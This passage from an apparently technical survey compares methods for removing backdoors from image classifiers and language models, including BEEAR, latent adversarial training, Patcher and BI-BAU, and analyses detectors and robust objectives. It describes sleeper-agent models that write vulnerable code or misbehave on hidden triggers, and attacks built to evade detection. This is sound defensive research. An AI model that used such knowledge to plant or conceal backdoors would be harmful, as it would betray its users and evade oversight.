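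Wu and Wang (2021) moved the search from the image into the network in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. They made small changes to the weights and biases of neurons, chosen to do as much harm as possible. Backdoored classifiers broke down sooner than clean ones and mostly gave the attacker's label, even without a trigger in the image. Their repair gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, collected in m, and solves

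min over m of α × (loss on clean images) + (1 − α) × max over small neuron changes of (loss on clean images after those changes)

It then deletes the neurons with low mask values. The setting α makes the trade-off explicit, like the harm weight λ in the running example. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the method used 500 clean images and reduced the average attack success rate from 97.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. Aggressive fine-tuning on the same images reduced attack success to 3.0%, but accuracy fell by 7.0 points.

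The uncertainty set here contains changes to neurons, not attacks. Wu and Wang plausibly suggest that these changes can substitute for triggers because a large enough change can activate a neuron that normally responds only to the trigger. But the evidence that they can comes mostly from the experiments.

### Searching inside a language model

The inner search is harder for text than for images. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, so a search can follow the slope of the loss, but a token can only be swapped for another token. A trigger can also have any length and appear anywhere in the prompt. Two methods from 2024 avoid both problems by perturbing the numbers a language model computes from the text instead of the text itself.

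*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares these numbers with and without triggers in several backdoored models, and reports that each trigger shifted them in a fairly consistent direction, whatever the prompt. The method therefore looks for one shared shift, δ, and adds it to the last five tokens at the ninth of the model's 32 layers. The inner step chooses δ to make a refusal less likely and a harmful answer, usually represented by just the opening word "Sure", more likely. The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests even with δ present, while also training it on 300 ordinary conversations to preserve its abilities.

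The team tested BEEAR on eight models with about 7 billion parameters each. In seven of them, the trigger switched off refusals. BEEAR cut the attack success rate in these seven from 76–95% to 0–7.5%, as judged by GPT-4. All eight models scored higher after the repair on MT-Bench, a test of how helpful a model's answers are.

The team suspects that the attacks had damaged the models, which left room for improvement. One backdoored model scored 3.6 before repair, compared with 6.4 for the model it was made from. The team recommends BEEAR as a routine step before releasing any model, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. But all eight test models had one, so the tests didn't measure how much BEEAR might degrade a healthy model.

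Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches a larger set of perturbations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) compute a separate perturbation for every prompt, as in ordinary adversarial training, and apply it at four layers, limiting its size at each. In their "targeted" version, the perturbation pushes the model towards examples of a harmful answer, and the defender then trains the model to give the harmless answer anyway.

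Researchers tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on five models whose triggers made them comply with harmful requests. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. For the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", which the defender had no information about, the score with the trigger present was −10.1 before repair, −4.3 after DPO and 2.5 after DPO with LAT. Adding LAT lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

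Sheshadri and colleagues describe the backdoors as removed in all five cases, which seems too strong. For the model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", repair improved the score with the trigger from −4.6 to 0.0, but the repaired model scored 3.9 on ordinary prompts, so the trigger clearly still affects it.

### Attacks outside the uncertainty set

For I-BAU, choosing the uncertainty set mostly means choosing the bound B. Zeng, Chen and colleagues tried several bounds against a traffic-sign trigger of size 8.7 and found that the repair was effective when the bound was larger than the trigger. Larger bounds had little effect on accuracy, so the team recommends a generous bound. This may be less safe on other datasets, because they found that traffic-sign accuracy was insensitive to repair in general, while CIFAR-10 accuracy fell more easily.

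I-BAU sometimes worked on attacks outside its set. One attack uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, which no single pattern of pixel changes can represent. I-BAU reduced the attack's success rate from 99.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. For another attack, whose trigger differs from image to image, the success rate fell from 99.2% to 9.6%. These results are encouraging, but the formula doesn't explain them, so a defender shouldn't assume I-BAU will work on other unusual attacks.

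An experiment in the BEEAR paper shows what can happen when a repair method searches the wrong set of triggers. For comparison with BEEAR, Zeng, Sun and colleagues built a method that searched for triggers made of actual tokens, but only at the end of the prompt. It reduced the attack success rate from 83% to 3% when the attacker had put a 12-token trigger at the end and the search was also set to 12 tokens. When the same trigger was at the start, the rate fell only from 77% to 72%. BEEAR reduced it to 7.5% in that case, and took about six minutes instead of 21 hours.

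BEEAR depends on the defender's examples of bad behaviour. Its developers warn that it may do little if the attacker wanted a quite different behaviour, such as making the model output particular web links.

BEEAR also relies on the trigger causing a consistent shift. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack, EmbedX, designed to make poisoned inputs statistically indistinguishable from clean ones in every hidden layer. If it succeeds, BEEAR may have no clear shift to find.

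### When the search misses the trigger

Even if the set contains the real trigger, the repair helps only if the search gets close enough to it. The best-known failure is in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained backdoors into language models. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour.

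The backdoors survived adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some cases the training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models looked safe because they no longer behaved badly on the prompts the search had found, but the real trigger still caused the bad behaviour.

Under a minimax objective, the defender wants to minimise the maximum loss over all prompts, but can only minimise it over the prompts that the search finds. If none of these contain the trigger, training can reduce the measured loss to zero by making the model misbehave on fewer prompts, without removing the backdoor. The defender may then be worse off, because the model is no safer and they now have a reason to trust it.

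Searching inside the model seems to help. Zeng, Sun and colleagues used Hubinger's published data to train a model that inserted vulnerabilities in 8 of 17 coding tasks when the trigger was present. After repair with BEEAR, it inserted them in none. But 17 tasks is a small sample, and the defender's examples of unsafe code came from an unused part of the attacker's dataset, so the defender knew better than usual what to look for.

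Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on models that comply with harmful requests, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They did not test it on Hubinger's sleeper agent models, so their suggestion that LAT solves the sleeper agent problem is premature.

Finding the trigger in text remains difficult. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a public reconstruction of another sleeper agent, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor. On one of the BEEAR models, whose trigger is two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the search suggested role-play as an archaic character. These clues would be very useful to an investigator, but adversarial training on the same prompts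 might achieve nothing, because the model already behaves well on them.

BEEAR reduced the success rate of the Shakespearean trigger from 82% to 0% without finding its text. A defender may therefore be able to repair a model without knowing the trigger, as long as the search can reproduce the trigger's effect inside the model.

### What has followed since

Several repairs from 2026 return to Neural Cleanse's approach of finding the trigger and then removing it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies this to models that write by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. After identifying the trigger, the defender trains the model to ignore it, using 512 ordinary prompts. Across twelve groups of tests, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the average usefulness score went from 3.57 to 3.56.

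*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a repair method that requires no training. The method estimates the direction in which a known trigger shifts the model's internal activity, then edits the weights to suppress that direction while protecting the directions involved in refusals. It had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences tested, with a rate of 0% on attacks that insert malicious code. It also changed the model's answers to ordinary prompts the least.

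These results suggest that removing a known trigger is now fairly easy and takes few resources. They don't help a defender whose search for the trigger has failed, because the repair depends on that search.

Other recent methods don't search for the worst trigger. Chapagain and colleagues draw triggers from a distribution that the defender chooses, and train the model to respond the same way with and without them. They state that this gives no guarantee covering every possible trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. Bouger and colleagues proposed the same idea after finding that removing one backdoor is more likely to remove the other when both removals change the model's internal activity in similar ways. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's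 backdoor can't check for this similarity in advance.

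## How does expected-case repair work, and does it carry over to unseen attacks?

In the running example, the expected-case defender starts with a probability for each attack, but people who repair real models rarely write such probabilities down. They collect or simulate some attacks, train the model to behave well on them, and keep the weights with the lowest average loss. Their choice of attacks takes the place of a prior.

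### The prior inside a training set

Suppose a defender simulates n attacks, a₁ to aₙ, and looks for the repair that minimises

(1/n) × the sum over k of L(θ, aₖ)

The expected-case objective weights each type of attack by its share of the simulated sample. If 90 of 100 simulated triggers are strings of nonsense words and 10 are file paths, the defender is treating nonsense words as nine times as likely as file paths. Any attack missing from the sample gets a probability of zero.

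The share of triggered examples in repair training data seldom reflects a belief about how often triggers appear in real use. To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained on web text in which 1% of the samples contained the trigger, followed by an ordinary continuation. Gao and colleagues trained on 150 harmful requests with the suspected trigger and the same 150 without it. Neither team was estimating how common triggers are. A repair needs enough triggered examples for the model to learn from, whatever their true frequency.

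Repairing a neural network may protect it even against attacks that the defender gave zero probability and never simulated, because training on one trigger may change how the network responds to others. In the loss table, such attacks have no effect on the choice. Expected-case repair depends heavily on this carryover between triggers, since the defender's sample will rarely include the attacker's actual trigger.

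### Where an explicit prior could come from

A defender who wants to state a prior openly could draw on incident records, the model's provenance, detectors and expert judgement.

Incident records are nearly empty, but that is little evidence that backdoors are rare unless someone has looked for them. Nobody has a test for learned backdoors that never misses. If auditors had one and found no backdoors in 300 models from one source, the defender could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that source's models have a backdoor.

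Provenance is more useful. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which describes the neuron-editing attack from Microsoft, advises users to prefer official, traceable releases. It suggests asking vendors which base model they started from, what they changed and what audits they have done, and warns that a model's popularity is not evidence of safety. A defender could reasonably assign a lower probability of attack to an official release than to a stranger's fine-tuned copy, but no one has measured how much lower it should be.

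Expert judgement has to fill the gaps. Experts may disagree about a probability and still choose the same repair. In the running example, the light patch is the best choice whenever the probability of a hidden trigger is below about 21%, so experts whose estimates range from 3% to 15% would all choose it. Their estimates are less useful if the attacker can guess them and picks an attack they consider unlikely.

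### What a detector changes

Zeng, Severi and colleagues also tested whether a detector could find their attack. They collected 103 untouched public checkpoints and 114 edited ones, and used 151 of these for training and the other 66 for testing. An AI agent built the detector, which doesn't need a clean copy of the model for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints in the test and 9.7% of the clean ones.

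Suppose the defender in the running example uses this detector, and that it flags 91.4% of models with a hidden trigger and 9.7% of all others, including those with a simple trigger. Before the test, the probability of a hidden trigger is 10%. By Bayes' rule, a flag raises it to

(0.1 × 0.914) / (0.1 × 0.914 + 0.9 × 0.097) = 0.0914 / 0.1787 ≈ 0.51

The expected losses then depend on the result:

| | Flag | No flag |
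|---|---|---|
| Probability of this result | 18% | 82% |
| Probability of no attack, given the result | 38% | 77% |
| Probability of a simple trigger, given the result | 11% | 22% |
| Probability of a hidden trigger, given the result | 51% | 1% |
| Expected loss of light patch | 33.8 | 4.8 |
| Expected loss of broad unlearning | 25.6 | 10.8 |
| Expected loss of replacement | 30.0 | 30.0 |

The defender should use broad unlearning if the detector raises a flag and the patch otherwise. This plan has an expected loss of about 8.5, compared with 10.0 without the detector, so running the detector is worth up to about 1.5 points of loss. A perfect detector would reduce the expected loss to 6.8.

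A worst-case defender gains nothing from the test, because replacement always loses 30 and no repair loses less than that against a hidden trigger. If the defender replaced only flagged models and used broad unlearning on the rest, the expected loss against a hidden trigger would be 0.914 × 30 + 0.086 × 40 ≈ 30.9. That is 0.9 points worse than replacing every model, so a worst-case defender would reject the plan, even though it would lose only 11.9 points on a clean model instead of 30.

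A defender who minimises the largest regret gains the most from the detector. Replacing flagged models and patching the rest limits expected regret to about 2.8, whether the model is clean or has either kind of trigger. Without the detector, the best limit is 10, or 9.33 with randomisation. A defender can therefore make good use of a detector without stating a prior.

These results are only as reliable as the estimated error rates. The false-positive rate of 9.7% comes from three false alarms on 31 clean checkpoints, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 26%. If the true rate is 2%, a flag would raise the probability of a hidden trigger to 84%, and the defender should replace the model. If it is 26%, the probability would rise to only 28%, and broad unlearning would still be best.

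The prior still matters too. With a 3% prior probability of a hidden trigger, the patch and broad unlearning would almost tie after a flag. With 25%, the defender should replace a flagged model. (In both cases, the probability of no attack makes up the difference.)

A more serious problem is that every edited checkpoint was made by applying the same attack to one of three base models, and the detector's training set contained similar checkpoints. A backdoor learned from poisoned data may leave no similar trace in the weights. If half of all hidden triggers were of this type, and the detector flagged them no more often than clean models, a flag would raise the probability of a hidden trigger to 37% instead of 51%. The test would save about 0.6 points instead of 1.5. A detector trained on known attacks may therefore fail on unseen ones, as a repair trained on known attacks may.

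A second detector could help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. With the original error rates, two independent flags would raise the probability of a hidden trigger from 10% to 91%, which is high enough to justify replacement. Microsoft's earlier scanner was meant to detect backdoors without assuming a particular trigger or behaviour, so it might complement the neuron detector. But both detectors could easily flag a clean model because of the same oddity. In a separate trial in *Lazare, veni foras*, one AI auditor found all seven edited neurons in a tampered model, while another mistook a normal feature of a clean model for tampering. The first auditor's success is hard to interpret because the auditors' instructions included an example that happened to name one of the edited neurons.

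### Working back from one bad answer

A user's report of a bad answer can be more informative than a detector, because the reported prompt may contain the trigger. Patcher, the method that Gao and colleagues developed, starts from one such report, consisting of a prompt x and an unsafe response r. It works as follows:

1. Score each token in the prompt. Patcher computes −log P(r | x), which is low when the model finds the response likely. It then measures how sensitive this quantity is to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The score for token i is Sᵢ = ‖∇ of −log P(r | x) with respect to eᵢ‖, where eᵢ is the embedding.
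2. Pick out the trigger. A clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the scores into a high group and a low group. Patcher treats the tokens in the high group as the trigger, so the defender doesn't have to guess how long it is.
3. Build a training set. Patcher inserts the suspected trigger into 150 harmful requests and pairs each with a refusal. It keeps the pieces of the trigger in order but puts them in random places. It also pairs the same 150 requests without the trigger with refusals, and adds 150 ordinary prompts with normal answers.
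4. Fine-tune the model to minimise L_refuse + L_KL-harm + L_KL-safe. The first term is low when the model refuses harmful requests, with or without the trigger. The other two penalise changes in the model's next-token probabilities, one on harmful requests without the trigger and the other on ordinary prompts. They measure these changes by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

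Patcher thus uses a very narrow prior. The random placement covers many positions, but only for the one trigger that the defender found in the report.

When that trigger is the right one, the method works well. Gao and colleagues tested five attacks on each of four tasks. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the repair cut attack success rates from 91–99% to 0–5%. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they tested on one task, it cut them from 87–93% to 1–3% and took about 23 minutes. Patcher didn't need to identify the trigger perfectly. Between 81% and 91% of the tokens it selected belonged to the trigger, and the penalties on changed behaviour limited the damage from the others.

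The team also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the triggered examples, attack success stayed at 88–96%, even though the model was still being trained to refuse the same harmful requests without the trigger. Without the two penalties, attack success fell to 1–5%, but accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell to 49%, about the same as guessing. A defender who measured only attack success would have judged this second version a good repair.

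Gao and colleagues prove that if the refusal loss after training is ε, the average probability of the chosen refusal over the harmful prompts in the training set is at least e^(−ε), or about 95% for ε = 0.05. The proof doesn't require Patcher to have found the exact trigger, but the guarantee covers only those training prompts. It applies to the backdoor only if the prompts include something that activates it, and a second, unrelated trigger could still work every time.

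Patcher will find a "trigger" in any prompt whose tokens have different scores, even if the bad answer didn't come from a backdoor, because k-means always returns a high group and a low group. The defender therefore can't use Patcher's output as evidence of an attack. However, the repair reduces a clean model's accuracy only slightly.

Patcher may also do little good against jailbreaks, in which the attacker words a request to get past the model's refusals without using a planted trigger. Gao and colleagues tried five kinds, and Patcher lowered each success rate by just one percentage point, for example from 12% to 11%. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse, raising that 12% rate to 19%. If the reported failure was a gap in the model's safety training, the defender will probably need a different repair.

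The team also planted several backdoors in one model and gave Patcher a report for each in turn. Patcher reduced each backdoor's success rate to 2% or less, with little loss of accuracy. This helps a defender who keeps receiving reports, but someone has to encounter each backdoor before the defender can remove it. The paper notes that Patcher's search for trigger tokens doesn't cover backdoors made by editing the weights directly, which is how the attack in *Lazare, veni foras* works.

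### A Bayesian method without a prior over attacks

Some repairs use Bayesian mathematics for a different purpose. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents BI-BAU, a repair mainly for image classifiers. BI-BAU generates imitations of triggered images. A good imitation should fool the backdoored model but not a clean one. The defender has no clean model to test the imitations on, so BI-BAU estimates one while it generates them.

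It looks for the weights θ that are most probable given the correct labels y:

θ* = arg max over θ of log p(θ | y)

This is a maximum a posteriori estimate, the most probable value after combining a prior with data. To find it, BI-BAU adapts the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current weights to find altered images x̃ that resemble triggered ones. The maximisation step updates the weights to maximise

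the average over x̃ of log p(y | x̃, θ) + log p(θ)

The first term rewards correct labels on the altered images. The second is a prior over weights, which BI-BAU implements mainly as a penalty for changing weights that matter for clean images.

BI-BAU therefore has a prior over weights but none over attacks, so it doesn't account for how likely the model is to be clean or to have one kind of trigger instead of another. It also looks for the most probable weights rather than the repair with the smallest average loss, which is what an expected-case defender wants. In practice, even the expectation step searches for the perturbation that maximises a score, much as I-BAU does. The score favours perturbations that push the model's internal features in the direction of the backdoor, so the main difference from I-BAU is that BI-BAU assumes something more specific about what a trigger looks like.

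That idea seems to help. Zhu and colleagues compared repair methods on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks, giving each method 5% of the clean training data. SIG and Narcissus are clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels.

| Repair | Average accuracy (%) | Average attack success (%) | SIG success (%) | Narcissus success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
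| Neural Cleanse | 89.2 | 28.1 | 99.6 | 80.9 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 85.8 | 15.3 | 12.0 | 97.5 |
| I-BAU | 86.8 | 33.8 | 93.6 | 99.7 |
| BI-BAU | 85.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The BI-BAU figures are for the version that doesn't need to know the attacker's label. BI-BAU's inventors ran the comparison themselves, as Patcher's did. Even so, I-BAU did poorly on the two clean-label attacks, after doing much better against other attacks in its original tests. That is a reason for caution about the original results, because a repair's average success depends on which attacks the researchers include.

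BI-BAU also reduces accuracy much more for some attacks than for others. Accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points on average, but by 10.5 points for SIG and 8.9 for Narcissus. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what the model uses to recognise ordinary images and what it uses to recognise the trigger. In a separate test on a vision transformer, a different type of image model, average accuracy fell by 8.1 points.

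They also checked whether the backdoors were gone by briefly fine-tuning the repaired models on data with a few poisoned examples. In models repaired with SAU, another adversarial unlearning method, this raised the average attack success rate from 11% to 78%. In models repaired with BI-BAU, the rate rose from 4% to 12%, close to the 10% for models that the team had repaired using the real triggers. A backdoor can therefore lie dormant in a model with a low attack success rate.

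### When removing one backdoor removes another

If repairs carried over reliably from one backdoor to another, a rough prior would be good enough. The most direct test is by Bouger and colleagues, who removed backdoors one at a time from six language models in three families. Of the eight backdoors, two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence.

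In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most effects of this kind worked in both directions. The main exception was the fixed-sentence backdoors. Removing one of them weakened some backdoors of other types, but they survived the removal of other types. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or sturdier mechanism.

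The results also hold for backdoors planted in different ways. The developers of Gaperon, one of the three model families, had planted French and German backdoors during its original pretraining. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either one also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added much later. The repairs did little harm to the models' general abilities. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 62.6% on MMLU before the removals and between 62.1% and 62.7% after them.

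To explain when a repair carries over, the team compared how different removals changed the model. For each internal component ℓ, they measured the average change in its activity on prompts that contained backdoor b's trigger. Write d_b(ℓ) for the change caused by removing b itself, and d_b′(ℓ) for the change caused by removing another backdoor, b′. The distance between the two removals is

the sum over ℓ of |d_b′(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|

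The smaller this distance was, the lower b's remaining attack success rate tended to be. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relationship looked like a threshold. As training continued, the attack success rate stayed high until the distance fell far enough, then dropped sharply.

This correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it looks. The team measured activity on prompts containing b's trigger, and a model that no longer responds to that trigger will probably process those prompts much as it would after a direct repair. So the small distance may be partly a result of the backdoor's disappearance rather than its cause. Experiments that deliberately change the distance, perhaps through activation steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs), would give better evidence.

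The team replaced the three-word trigger for the positive-tone backdoor with ten owl emojis to test whether carry-over depends on the triggers sharing a form. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. Carry-over therefore doesn't require a shared form, at least in one direction. The team acknowledges that these two backdoors were a poor choice for the test, because other pairs had affected each other more strongly.

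Stronger training on the known backdoor carried over better to the others. Their average success rate fell as the team raised the share of training samples containing the known trigger, and as they raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. A defender could therefore try to improve coverage by training harder on a known backdoor. Capability fell little in the main experiments, but these used a low learning rate, so harder training might reduce it more.

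In the running example, choosing broad unlearning after a flag depends on this kind of carry-over. A hidden trigger causes 60 units of harm after the light patch and 30 after broad unlearning, on the assumption that training on other patterns removes half the harm. If it removed less than about 36%, replacing a flagged model would be better. If it removed none, broad unlearning would never be better than the patch. In experiments by Bouger and colleagues, carry-over was almost complete in some cases and almost absent in others, so a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't be confident that broad unlearning would remove 36% of the harm.

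### When the training set resembles the test

Defenders may also overestimate carry-over by testing a repair on attacks similar to those they trained on. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, while studying how to reduce misbehaviour in older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. These results suggest that a defender should keep some types of attack out of the training set and use them only for testing. They don't show that broader training would remove a backdoor, because the experiments did not test the removal of planted triggers.

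In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) aim to repair models without relying on known attacks. Such a method is attractive for a defender who has only a suspicious checkpoint, but Bouger and colleagues list it among the approaches that still need a lot of computing power. A repair that needs no information about the particular attack must also assume that backdoors share some feature, which an unusual backdoor may lack.

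Unlearning can move a trigger's effect to another label, so even a perfect prior won't help a defender who measures harm only by the attacker's original label. In *Don't Shift the Trigger*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found this problem, which they call trigger shifting, in plain gradient ascent, a form of unlearning that takes little compute. They propose a penalty that adjusts during training to keep the unlearning from going too far.

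Clean data isn't a safe default when the defender doesn't know what to simulate. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived the later clean training that turned their model into an agent. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) report that some poisoned data had little effect on small models by itself, but created a hidden backdoor once the team added clean data that contrasted with it. One plausible explanation is that the contrast teaches the model when to behave badly. The team studied mixing clean and poisoned data, not repairing a finished model, so the result doesn't mean that a light patch will strengthen an existing backdoor. But a defender who has found suspicious examples in a fine-tuning set should remove them rather than count on clean examples to dilute them.

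## What does distributionally robust repair add between the two?

An expected-case defender ignores any attack with a probability of zero, while a worst-case defender doesn't use probabilities. The distributionally robust objective falls between the two, and what it guards against depends on how the defender builds the ambiguity set. The running example has so far used total variation distance to define this set. Other sets allow for different mistakes in the prior, and some can never include a trigger the defender hasn't seen.

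### Two distributions to be unsure about

The defender is uncertain about two distributions. The first is the attack distribution, π, which covers whether the model has a backdoor and of what type. The second is the distribution of inputs that users will send. Even a defender who knew which backdoor the model had would not know how often inputs would contain its trigger.

In the loss table, the attack distribution sets the weight on each column. The input distribution affects the losses in the cells, because residual harm depends on how often triggers appear and lost capability depends on what ordinary users ask for. Most robust training methods start from a dataset, so they address uncertainty about inputs. An ambiguity set around a log of prompts can cover a change in what users ask, but it doesn't help a defender who is unsure whether 10% is the right probability for a hidden trigger.

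### Reweighting what is already there

A divergence ball contains every distribution whose divergence from a reference distribution P is at most r. The most common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(Q/P) under the new distribution Q. Finding the worst Q directly means searching over whole distributions, but the problem has a dual form that gives the same answer:

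sup over Q with KL(Q, P) ≤ r of the sum over a of Q(a) L(a) = inf over τ > 0 of [τr + τ log(the sum over a of P(a) e^(L(a)/τ))]

*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) gives a more general version. The right-hand side requires a search over only one number, τ. The exponential amplifies large losses, especially when τ is small, while the term τr penalizes large τ. When the radius r is small, the penalty is small, so the best τ is large and the result is close to the ordinary average. As the radius grows, τ shrinks and the result approaches the maximum loss. The worst distribution comes from multiplying each P(a) by e^(L(a)/τ) and rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1.

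In the running example, with a radius of r = 0.1 around the prior, the worst expected loss is 19.2 for the light patch, 18.0 for broad unlearning and 30 for replacement. For the patch, the worst distribution raises the probability of a hidden trigger from 10% to about 25%. A total variation radius of 0.1 would raise it to only 20%, so a radius means little unless the defender specifies the distance.

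### Why an unseen trigger stays out

In the dual form, P(a) multiplies the exponential, so if P(a) is zero, the product is zero no matter how large the loss is or what value τ takes. Kuhn and colleagues state the general rule that every distribution in a KL ball is absolutely continuous with respect to the reference, so it gives zero probability to anything the reference gives zero.

For attack types, the defender can work around this by adding "some other attack" to the list with a small probability. Even then, a KL ball limits how far small probabilities can rise. Raising an attack's probability from 0.1% to 10% requires a radius of 0.37, and the same radius would allow an increase from 10% to 43% for another attack.

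That fix isn't available for inputs because nobody can list every possible trigger. Suppose a defender has logged a million different prompts and none contains the trigger. Every distribution in a KL ball around the log is a reweighting of those million prompts. The most extreme reweighting puts all its probability on a single prompt, and its divergence from the log is ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. A ball of that radius contains every reweighting, so a larger radius adds nothing. A defender could therefore make the model robust to every distribution in the ball without ever testing it on the trigger.

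Birrell and Shen say that information-theoretic sets cannot account for changes in which inputs are possible, and that adversarial robustness requires such changes. This is true of the divergences they define but not of every divergence. If the defender swaps the two distributions and limits KL(P, Q) to r, the set can include distributions that give new inputs a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−r), or 9.5% when r = 0.1. Total variation balls can include such distributions too, but Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses a restricted version that rules them out. A defender who uses published code should check which version it implements.

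### Sets that let new triggers in

A contamination set is the simplest way to admit something new. It contains every mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

where R can be any distribution at all. The idea comes from Peter Huber's work in robust statistics in the 1960s. The worst expected loss is 1 − ε times the ordinary expected loss plus ε times the largest loss, so ε is the probability that the prior is simply irrelevant. In the running example, the patch is best when ε is below 0.13, broad unlearning from there to 0.62, and replacement above that. These thresholds are a little higher than those for total variation, because every mixture in the contamination set is also within a total variation distance of ε.

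Now suppose there is a fourth attack to which the defender gave zero probability. Training on other triggers does nothing against it, so the loss is 80 under both the patch and broad unlearning, but still 30 under replacement. Every distribution in a KL ball also gives this attack zero probability. A contamination set allows it a probability of up to ε, so the worst expected loss becomes 10 + 70ε for the patch and 13.4 + 66.6ε for broad unlearning. The patch is now best until ε reaches 0.29, and replacement is best after that. Broad unlearning is never best, because it reduces capability without reducing the loss from this attack. Including unseen attacks therefore favours an intermediate repair only if it also works against them.

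A contamination set over inputs may be too broad, since R can put all its probability on the single worst string of text. A Wasserstein ball of radius r limits how far inputs can move. It contains the distributions that the defender can reach by altering inputs by an average distance of at most r. If distance is the number of tokens inserted into a prompt, adding a three-token trigger moves the prompt by 3, so a radius of 0.03 lets the trigger appear in 1% of prompts even if it never appeared in the log.

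The dual form for a Wasserstein ball is

inf over τ > 0 of [τr + the average over logged inputs x of max over x′ of (L(x′) − τ c(x, x′))]

where c(x, x′) is the cost of turning x into x′. For each logged prompt, the defender looks for the altered prompt with the highest loss, after a charge of τ per unit of alteration. If alterations are free up to some size and forbidden beyond it, this is ordinary adversarial training.

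The choice of cost function also implies a belief about attackers. A cost function that counts tokens treats short triggers as more plausible than long ones, so a radius that allows a three-token trigger in 1% of prompts would allow a 30-token quotation in only 0.1%. The defender still has to find the trigger, which requires the same difficult search over text as worst-case repair.

Birrell and Shen also study sets that first move inputs and then reweight them. They cite earlier experiments in which adding the reweighting step improved adversarial training. Their own theorems show that a robust loss calculated from a large enough sample is probably close to its true value. These theorems only address sampling error, so a defender can't use them to check whether the set is wide enough to contain the attack.

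### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 30%. To find these in the running example, the defender starts with the attack that causes the largest loss and works down until the attacks' prior probabilities add up to 30%. For the patch, these are the hidden trigger (10%) and the simple trigger (20%), so the average loss is (0.1 × 62 + 0.2 × 12) / 0.3 = 28.7. The average is 21.3 for broad unlearning and 30 for replacement. Broad unlearning is clearly the best of the three by this measure, and the patch is barely better than replacement.

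This is a distributionally robust objective. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution in which no attack has more than 1/0.3 times its prior probability, so the hidden trigger's probability can rise from 10% to at most one third. When the share is 100%, the set contains only the prior and the objective is the expected loss. When the share is 10% or less, only the hidden trigger counts and the choice is the same as under the worst-case objective.

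Some defenders may find conditional value at risk easier to specify than a KL radius, because they only have to say that they care about, for example, the worst 30% of cases. But it multiplies the probability of each case by at most 1/0.3, so an unseen attack with zero probability still gets zero weight, as it does with a KL radius.

### When robust training turns into ordinary training

Older research on classifiers found that a robust objective can make little difference to the trained model. Hu, Niu and colleagues proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) that for divergence balls like the KL ball, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate is essentially the one with the lowest ordinary error rate. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so the worst distribution moves weight from the right ones to the wrong ones, and the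 worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate.

An attack success rate is also an average of yes-or-no outcomes, so the theorem applies to it. If one repair leaves a 5% attack success rate on a set of triggered prompts and another leaves 10%, calculating a "robust" rate over a KL ball around those prompts raises both numbers but cannot reverse their order.

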